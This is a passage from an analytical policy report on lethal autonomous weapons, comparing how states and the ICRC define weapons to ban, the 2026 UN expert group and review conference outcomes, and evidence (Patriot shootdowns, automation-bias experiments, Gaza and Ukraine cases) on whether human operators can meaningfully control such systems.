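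Britain could gain some of that clarity without giving up its ratings. The ministry could refer every weapon that can attack without an operator's approval to a minister, whatever safeguards its designers promise, and base the rating on how often operators catch mistakes in realistic trials. Japan could publish examples of what its reviewers accept as human involvement. The ground vehicle's second mode would be a good first example.

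## States that rule out some autonomous weapons, and how they define them

Britain and Japan let officials judge, project by project, whether a weapon has enough human involvement. Several other governments instead define a class of autonomous weapon that they would ban, and would let armed forces use the rest under conditions. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's researchers, describes the version that the ICRC promotes. That version would ban weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for all others.

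How a government defines the banned weapons matters more than whether it supports a ban, because with a narrow enough definition it can support one without giving up any weapon it has or wants.

### France, Germany and the Netherlands

France's definition comes from its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister. In April 2021 the committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, including those for attacking targets, beyond the framework its users have set. It can also act without an assessment of the situation by military commanders. Ministers had already rejected these weapons, and the committee advised France to renounce them. It also advised France to continue research on autonomy so French forces could defend themselves against enemies who used such weapons.

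A partially autonomous weapon may identify and attack targets, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and taken responsibility. They must define the mission and its limits in time and space. The weapon may not change its rules of engagement or begin a different mission without the commanders' approval. The committee also wanted legal reviews, trained users and a way to deactivate the weapon in an emergency.

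Under the French rules, a commander could send a munition to hunt for missile launchers in one valley for half an hour. The munition would select which launchers to hit but would still count as only partially autonomous. It would be closer to the banned class if, without human direction, it extended its search to the next valley or added fuel lorries to its targets. The French distinction therefore depends on whether a person sets the rules of the search, while the American one depends on whether a person selects the target.

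German governments have rejected lethal weapons that are completely beyond human control, and the coalition that took office in 2021 promised to work for an international ban on them. In 2018, German diplomats had defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, telling the UN expert group that such weapons must be able to learn and develop self-awareness. Nobody had built a self-aware weapon or knew how to test for one, so a ban using that definition would not have applied to any weapon.

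The Dutch definition is broader. In 2015 two advisory councils described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria after a person has decided to deploy it, in an attack that nobody can stop once it has begun. The Dutch government accepted this definition, which fits some existing munitions. It holds that people can exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop", by planning the attack, choosing the type of target and deciding to launch. It would ban only fully autonomous weapons, over which people have no such control.

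In July 2022 the three countries joined Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

No competent army wants a weapon that ignores its commanders, so supporters of such a ban would give up almost nothing. The ban might still be worthwhile, because a government under pressure in a war could be tempted to use machines that it would reject today. But most of the proposal's effect would come from its conditions on partially autonomous weapons, which are its least precise part. They require limits on area and time without specifying how large or how long.

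### China's five features

China also separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group listed five basic features of an unacceptable weapon. China had used the same list in 2018, when its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, is an example of how the list applies. China itself bought Harpys in the 1990s.

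| Feature | What it means in the Chinese paper | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes, it can kill a radar's crew |
| Autonomy | People do not intervene or exercise control at any point in the task | Partly: it attacks alone, but people decide where it searches |
| No way to terminate it | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Arguably, although it destroys itself if it finds no radar |
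| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situations or targets | No, it responds only to radar signals |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected | No, it follows fixed rules |

The Harpy has one of the five features and arguably two more. If a weapon must have all five, as the list appears to require, the Harpy does not count as unacceptable, even though no person approves the radar it hits. The ban also would not cover a version that attacked any vehicle of a certain shape, as long as it did not learn in flight.

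A weapon is banned only if it meets every condition on the list, so each added condition can only narrow the ban. The Chinese paper describes the list as open-ended, so the ban could narrow further. A manufacturer could also take a weapon out of the banned class by changing a single feature, for instance by freezing its software before launch or adding an off switch. The weapons still covered by the ban would already be unlawful, because international humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks.

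A ban might be more useful if it covered weapons with two of the features, autonomy and the lack of any way to stop an attack. Banning weapons with any one of the features would be absurd, since lethality alone would rule out rifles. The narrower ban would probably cover the Harpy, so states that own such munitions can be expected to resist it.

China does not class every weapon outside the ban as acceptable. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A Harpy out of contact with its operators would not meet these conditions, so it would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The paper does not explain what armies may do with weapons that fit neither category.

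### Russia and others that resist new rules

Russia opposes banning any class of autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that there are no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". According to the United Nations transcript, he also claimed that such weapons have big advantages in complying with humanitarian law. Russia accepts the importance of human control but wants each state to choose its own "forms and methods" of control. On that basis, Russia could treat the V2U, which reportedly chooses its own targets, as under human control because a person launched it.

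Russia has also offered a narrow definition. In papers for the expert group, it described a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed, fully autonomous machine, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance means munitions, so the definition arguably excludes all loitering munitions, including the V2U and the Harpy.

Israel, where a state-owned company makes the Harpy, supports further talks but insists that the results so far do not settle what kind of document should follow. Its most detailed objection was to a draft clause against using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. According to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article on the final week of talks, the delegation said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does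 not require users to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it lawfully.

Israel is right that the law does not expect commanders to foresee everything. A commander who checks carefully before bombing a bridge has not broken the law just because a bus unexpectedly drives onto it. But that commander knows which bridge the bomb will hit, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike. A reasonable effort by that user should include asking whether anyone can predict the result well enough to launch.

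India, which operates Israeli loitering munitions, asked the September meeting to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and not to restrict research and development. It wanted the expert group to keep deliberating and share experience of how states apply the principles they have already agreed. Its delegate added that states "inhabit different security realities", in effect rejecting a common limit.

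Turkey's reservations were the most extensive. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate accepted the group's report only on the understanding that it created no new legal duties. The delegate said references to human control should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the talks should not lead to a binding treaty, and that nothing in the report should require companies to share source code or training data.

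All four governments argue that existing law is enough, a view Australia has shared. Their position is consistent, since they do not claim to support a ban while defining the banned weapons so narrowly that none would qualify. But existing law has no rule on how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, and these governments would let each state judge that for itself.

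### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts the ban on anti-personnel weapons into treaty language. The clause would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

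For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit attacks to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, but they may not stay that way. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon that identifies the bus by its shape could not detect the change. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the weapon's launch and impact.

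The Harpy could remain in use under this proposal, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. But its users would have to limit where and for how long it searched, and know whether its seeker could mistake a civilian signal for a military one. The proposal is therefore stricter than the Chinese list, but it would not require armies to scrap every weapon that selects its own targets.

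### Should weapons that target people be illegal?

The ICRC argues that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The main problem is that a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but a drone with a thermal camera may detect only a warm human shape. Using the drone to attack everyone in an area who matches its target profile may also violate the ban on "no quarter", which forbids forces to fight on the basis that nobody will survive.

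Civilians can resemble soldiers too. 한겨레21 gives the example of software that is trained to recognise men with rifles but learns to look for anyone holding something long and thin. It might then attack a person with an umbrella or a crutch.

The ICRC also argues that once states build such weapons, police could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them. A small drone that recognises people would be easier to hide and misuse than an autonomous weapon that attacks warships.

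Opponents of a ban also have serious arguments. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and an accurate drone might kill fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise fire. A country with few soldiers and a long border may want machines to hold off infantry. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that even governments committed to humanitarian law may abandon a weapons ban when they feel threatened. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined that treaty, and the ICRC is now asking them to accept a similar rule for more capable weapons.

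The ban's distinction between people and objects also protects people inconsistently. It would protect a soldier on foot but not the crew of a tank, who may be just as willing to surrender. A motorcycle is an object, but a weapon that detects motorcycles in practice targets their riders. The words "otherwise represents one or more persons" might cover that case, though a manufacturer would probably argue that they don't.

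A ban on autonomous attacks on people would be hard to verify, because a software update could give a drone built to attack lorries a new target profile. Most rules about autonomous weapons have this problem. It would still be useful for an army to know that it could not lawfully train units, write doctrine or buy large stocks of weapons for such attacks.

The accuracy argument does not fully address the problem of surrender. A drone could be better than artillery at hitting soldiers and still be unable to recognise that one of them has stopped fighting. Artillery crews cannot always see this either, but they can stop firing when someone reports it. Banning only weapons that nobody can call off would address much of the military objection, but it would not satisfy people who think a machine should never choose a human target. Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life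 and death decisions* (3 December 2026) renewed the call for a specific ban after the expert group left that ban out of its text.

### What the expert group agreed in September

The expert group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention and "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the description a mixed success.

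This description is far broader than the French or Chinese definition of a banned weapon. It covers the Harpy, and it doesn't require that the weapon learn, rewrite its rules or escape its commanders' control. Before the group adopted the report by consensus, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that delegations understood the description to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A manufacturer might avoid the American definition by stating that an operator is meant to choose the targets, but could not avoid this one that way.

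The chair also explained an exception, similar to the American rule, for attacks on a "specific group of targets". It applies only when the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the group themselves. The exception would therefore not cover a swarm that loses the tanks its commander selected and starts looking for similar ones.

The breadth of the description creates a different problem. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. The final text requires only that the parts operate together, though the chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer may check it and any of several weapons may attack it. If everything capable of contributing counts as part of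 the weapon, states may have to legally review sensors and software that they never regarded as weapons.

The group agreed on a broad description partly because it attached few new duties to it. Most of the clauses that would have restricted these weapons disappeared in the final week. The June draft had included:

- a requirement that users be able to predict, trace and explain how a weapon works, and rely on it;
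- the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit;
- a rule against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully;
- a rule that a weapon may not materially change its targets or mission without human approval;
- legal reviews after changes that affect how a weapon selects or attacks targets;
- a limit on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself.

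Russia, India and Israel complained that words such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied with engineers' existing definitions, in which traceability means recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Turkey said that nobody could demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it had asked only for weapons whose behaviour people could predict, not for absolute predictability.

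The United States opposed the clause on anticipating effects because another clause already required users to obey international law. Israel objected that the clause went beyond the law, which is difficult to reconcile with the US objection. Austria protested that the wording had long been in the draft without any delegation objecting to it.

The loss of the rule on changing missions is especially awkward for France, whose definition of a banned weapon depends on whether the machine can rewrite the rules its users gave it. The agreed text no longer addresses this, and French diplomats want the next round of talks to return to it.

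### "Control and human judgement"

The September report affirms that forces need "control and human judgement" to use these weapons lawfully. The June draft said "human judgement and control", and delegations argued over the change. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan were among those that preferred the earlier order because the new one could allow control without human involvement.

The objection matters because, in the Australian concept of 2019, command belongs to people but a controller may be a machine. A state with a similar doctrine could read the September wording as requiring human judgement before launch and machine control afterwards. The June wording would have made it harder to argue that "human" applied only to judgement.

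Pakistan had proposed separating human judgement from human control in 2025. Human judgement means deciding legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Human control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Under this division, a commander who has good judgement but cannot control the weapon meets only part of what the law requires. Neither the September text nor the American standard clearly requires human control.

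The report includes some measures for preserving control, reducing bias and keeping people accountable. Norway welcomed these but complained that the list was incomplete. The ICRC criticised the report for mostly restating general rules when the people who build and use these weapons need specific guidance.

### The November conference and the votes in New York

The September report was meant to help the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, decide what to do next. By then a majority of the members wanted to negotiate. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, counted more than 70 states that accepted the expert group's work as a basis for negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots later counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one,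 according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The majority began the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how they weakened it step by step to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then just an instrument. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

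The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and its members will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate for treaty negotiations.

Both reactions are reasonable. The members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument rather than list what one might contain. But Russia and the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026, and the mandate does not require the drafters to restore the clauses lost in September.

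Supporters of a treaty outnumber opponents in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with India and Russia among those against. The resolution led to the Secretary-General's report on states' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Israel this time joining Russia in voting against.

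These resolutions are not binding, but they show that only a small minority of states oppose new rules. The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem will now have to look elsewhere. Singapore's delegate made the main argument against this in September, warning that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use such weapons. South Africa and South Korea also opposed moving the talks. A treaty without the major powers could still bind many armies and make it harder for their allies to use banned weapons alongside them, but it would not restrict Russia's use of the V2U.

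### What each state rules out

The table shows what each government would rule out beyond the humanitarian law that already binds its forces. Unlike the American directive, none of these positions is a standing order to armed forces.

| State | What it rules out | How it defines the banned weapon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Can change its operating rules beyond the set framework and act without an assessment by commanders | Government policy; the ethics committee's conditions are advice |
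| Germany | Lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control | No settled test; in 2018 diplomats treated learning and self-awareness as essential to autonomy | Political commitment and diplomatic position |
| Netherlands | Fully autonomous weapons | People have no meaningful control, even through planning and the decision to launch | Government policy and diplomatic position |
| China | Use of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Has five features, apparently all at once: lethal, autonomous, unstoppable, indiscriminate and evolving | Diplomatic position |
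| Russia | Nothing further | No banned class; its definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out ordnance | Diplomatic position |
| Israel | Nothing further | No banned class | Diplomatic position |
| India | Nothing further | No banned class | Diplomatic position |
| Turkey | Nothing further | No banned class; accepts the September description as a working text only | Diplomatic position |

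## Whether people can exercise the control that policies assign them

Governments that disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban still mostly expect a person to approve attacks, stop them or at least set their limits. They assume that this person can use that authority well, which requires enough time, a way to check what the machine reports, and the confidence to overrule it. Two invented examples show how a person may be unable to do this even when the numbers involved are ordinary.

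### Too many decisions

Suppose one operator supervises 24 drones, and each drone reports a possible target every six minutes. Together they produce four reports a minute. The operator needs 30 seconds to examine each report, so can handle only two a minute. After ten minutes, 20 reports are waiting. If a drone then reports a vehicle, the operator won't reach that report for another ten minutes, and by then the vehicle may have driven into a village.

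Hiring more operators preserves control best, because every report still gets its 30 seconds. Two operators would match the average rate, but reports tend to come in bursts, and two fully occupied people could never clear the resulting backlog. A third would add spare capacity. But armies want swarms partly so that they need fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American unit of 20 people that used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets, and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

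Approving reports in groups saves the operator time. If the operator approves ten reports at once and still takes 30 seconds, the work fills only a fifth of the operator's time. But each possible target gets only three seconds, which is very little time to notice that one of the ten vehicles is an ambulance. Grouping is safer when the operator has watched a convoy form than when software has assembled the group. Such software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice to make, according to War on the Rocks (2026), which attributes this to institutions that reward speed over deliberation.

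Under supervision by exception, the drones attack unless the operator objects. The operator can still examine only half of the reports, so half of the attacks go ahead without review, although all of them nominally have a human on the loop. If the software instead referred only doubtful cases to the operator, the workload would be manageable, but the operator would never see the mistakes that the software made with high confidence.

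The commander could also launch 12 drones instead of 24. The force would find fewer targets, but one operator could keep up on average. A limit on the number of machines per operator would be easy to write and test.

### Mostly false alarms

In the second example, the operator has plenty of time. Software scans 10 hostile objects and 990 harmless ones, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. On average it flags 9.5 hostile objects and 49.5 harmless ones as hostile. Only 16 per cent of its flags are right, although the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy.

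The operator approves every real target and rejects 80 per cent of the false alarms, so an average of 9.9 false alarms still pass. Slightly more than half of the approved attacks would therefore hit something harmless, even though the machine and the operator are both usually right.

Trials can hide this problem. If testers used 500 hostile and 500 harmless objects, the same software would be right 95 per cent of the time when it flagged an object. An operator who learned to trust it in those trials would then use it where five flags in six are wrong.

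Real forces have faced much worse ratios. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot air defence batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen somewhere.

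### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. The other nine succeeded against ballistic missiles.

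In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how crews came to depend on the automatic mode. The Army at first told units not to use it, because its rules handled ambiguous objects poorly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode too much.

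A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down the Tornado on 22 March 2003 as it returned to base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used broad criteria that covered many such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor view of the wider air traffic.

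The summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew as having "about one minute to decide" before they launched the missile. The crew therefore had a chance to correct the computer's mistake. They followed their rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

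After this accident, Hawley recounts, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired hit the F/A-18.

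An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army taught them to do. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training had not included this information. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic.

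The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made another accident less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval. Hawley notes that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Both accidents involved a system that was officially under human control. Hawley writes that the requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

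### What experiments show about trust in machines

People can rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Until recently, most studies of both used civilians. The results of newer studies with military participants are more mixed than the Patriot accidents suggest.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Australia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, and the experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and how thoroughly its source had supposedly been tested.

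Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people more trusting than none, which is a reason to avoid very short training courses. Some of the advice was right, however, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

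In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9 per cent for civilians. When only trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in practice.

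The cadets were no better at accepting correct AI advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials. Some participants may have been confident in their own answers, so the figure probably overstates distrust of machines. The similar rates still suggest that training people to question a machine's advice does not teach them when to accept it.

The largest of these military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a copy of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when information came from human analysts than when the same kind of information came from the AI system, especially if the strikes would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information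 removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) cautions that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The comparison also measures willingness to approve strikes, not accuracy. If explanations made participants more willing to approve strikes, that would be an improvement only when the strikes were justified.

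*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some used software that labels objects on a screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people felt sure of what they saw. This is reassuring about simple scenes, but operators need such software most when they cannot see clearly.

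These experiments show that over-reliance is not inevitable, but none of them reproduces a long, dull shift with a machine that is almost always right. In the aircraft test, about half of the advice was wrong, so people had good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Operators may therefore check a machine less carefully as it improves. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system and their own lives were under threat, so their behaviour is probably a better guide to combat than answers to a 12-minute survey.

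### Lost links in Ukraine

The best-documented use of onboard guidance in Ukraine falls between remote control and full autonomy. According to Just Security, the drones in Operation Spiderweb could keep flying without a signal, identify and rank targets with onboard software, and detonate by themselves on impact. An operator who lost the link could therefore lose the chance to cancel an attack, but had already chosen the target.

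The evidence that Russia's V2U chooses its own targets is weaker. Just Security dates the drone's deployment to February 2025, and the description of it as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, a party to the war. Examining a captured drone could show that it had the cameras and software to find a target alone, but might not show whether an operator had selected the target in a particular attack. The disputed case of the Kargu-2 in Libya has the same difficulty.

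### Rapid approval in Gaza and Iran

Kahn and colleagues report that Israel used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. How carefully people checked the results is disputed. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quotes on Schneier on Security, repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

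The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack, and that analysts had to check each target independently. According to the legal journal Justice, Israeli forces also have procedures that encourage critical use of AI. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think forces' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

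If that is right, the most important human decision came before any operator looked at a name. A commander who accepts lower confidence adds false targets to every operator's list. Twenty seconds might be enough for final approval after analysts have spent hours on a case, but it would be far too short as the only check. A force might be tempted to hurry because reviewing 37,000 suggestions takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would take 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

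In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. The speed of delivery does not show how long commanders took to decide. Faster delivery could even give them more time to think, unless the time saved was used to add more targets.

Shereshevsky worries that an operator using AI could check every target properly and still take part in far more destruction than before. People might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. The law does not require armies to attack every lawful target, and in the past they left many alone because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. Approving targets one at a time does not limit the total number of attacks, so someone more senior would have to set that limit.

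One of Shereshevsky's proposals is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Operators could apply this rule quickly but, as Shereshevsky acknowledges, an enemy that knew the number could protect its forces by placing them among enough civilians.

### Which remedies would help

After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but noted that courses had not become much longer. The Defense Science Board also wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises", which matter because crews who rehearse only routine situations learn to expect routine. The West Point results fit the view that education helps, although Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that it caused the difference.

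Training cannot give operators more time, though, so even an excellent operator will fall behind if four reports arrive each minute and each needs 30 seconds. Hawley also doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system for long periods. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Better screens could prevent some mistakes. American rules already require controls that show trained operators what a weapon will do. On Patriot, a separate command to fire would have stopped an order to prepare from becoming an order to attack. In the rare-target example, the screen could show that about one flag in six is right, which would be more useful than claiming 95 per cent accuracy.

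Explanations are less dependable. According to Kahn and colleagues, they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and the best designs make people check the machine's output for themselves. If this checking added ten seconds to each decision about the 24 drones, the backlog after ten minutes would rise from 20 reports to 25.

Limits on area and duration reduce both problems. Suppose the commander confines the search to a place with the same 10 hostile objects but only 90 harmless ones. The software raises 4.5 false alarms on average, and the same operator lets through 0.9 instead of 9.9. To do as well in the original area, the operator would have to reject about 98 per cent of the false alarms, which few people could manage. The operator would also have far fewer flags to review in the smaller area.

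These limits work only if someone knows where civilians are and the search ends before those civilians move. They also create a military disadvantage, because enemy forces often hide among civilians. Still, the limits help even when the operator is tired, so they are more dependable than a remedy that needs constant attention.

A weapon that stops when its link fails, as Vine's imaginary Australian aircraft does, has a similar advantage, because engineers can test this response and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. But jamming would then stop the attack, which is why forces in Ukraine want drones that can continue without a link. A reasonable compromise would let a drone finish the last few seconds of an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but never search for a new one. A civilian car could still pull up beside the target in those seconds. Stopping also doesn't suit every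 weapon. If a ship's defences stopped whenever a link failed, the crew would be exposed to the next missile.

### Could machines obey the law better than tired people?

People also make fatal mistakes that automation did not cause. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. A rule that human judgement always overrides the system would not have saved the passengers.

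In the rare-target example, 9.9 harmless objects come under attack when an operator checks the software's classifications. To match that without an operator, the software would have to misclassify only 1 per cent of harmless objects instead of 5 per cent. Keeping the operator would still reduce the number attacked, to about two if the operator rejected 80 per cent of the false alarms as before, or to about eight if the operator had grown complacent and rejected only 20 per cent. In this example, even a careless human check is better than none, although it prevents far fewer mistaken attacks than a careful one.

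The comparison changes if waiting for a person leads to deaths, as it might on a ship under missile attack. The comparison also covers only identifying targets. The law requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and to notice when someone surrenders, and a machine that is better at recognising tanks may be no better at either of these tasks. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre also describes a concern that soldiers who can blame a machine for mistakes may take less care to avoid them.

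Forces could gain some of the benefit without letting machines choose when to attack if they required authorisation from both a person and a machine before a weapon fires. Under that rule, the Vincennes would have had to hold fire as long as its combat system identified the aircraft as civilian. The machine would sometimes block a lawful attack. A drone hunting lorries would then usually lose only a target, but a ship defending itself could lose its crew. The ship's commander would therefore need an override, which the crew of the Vincennes would probably have used.
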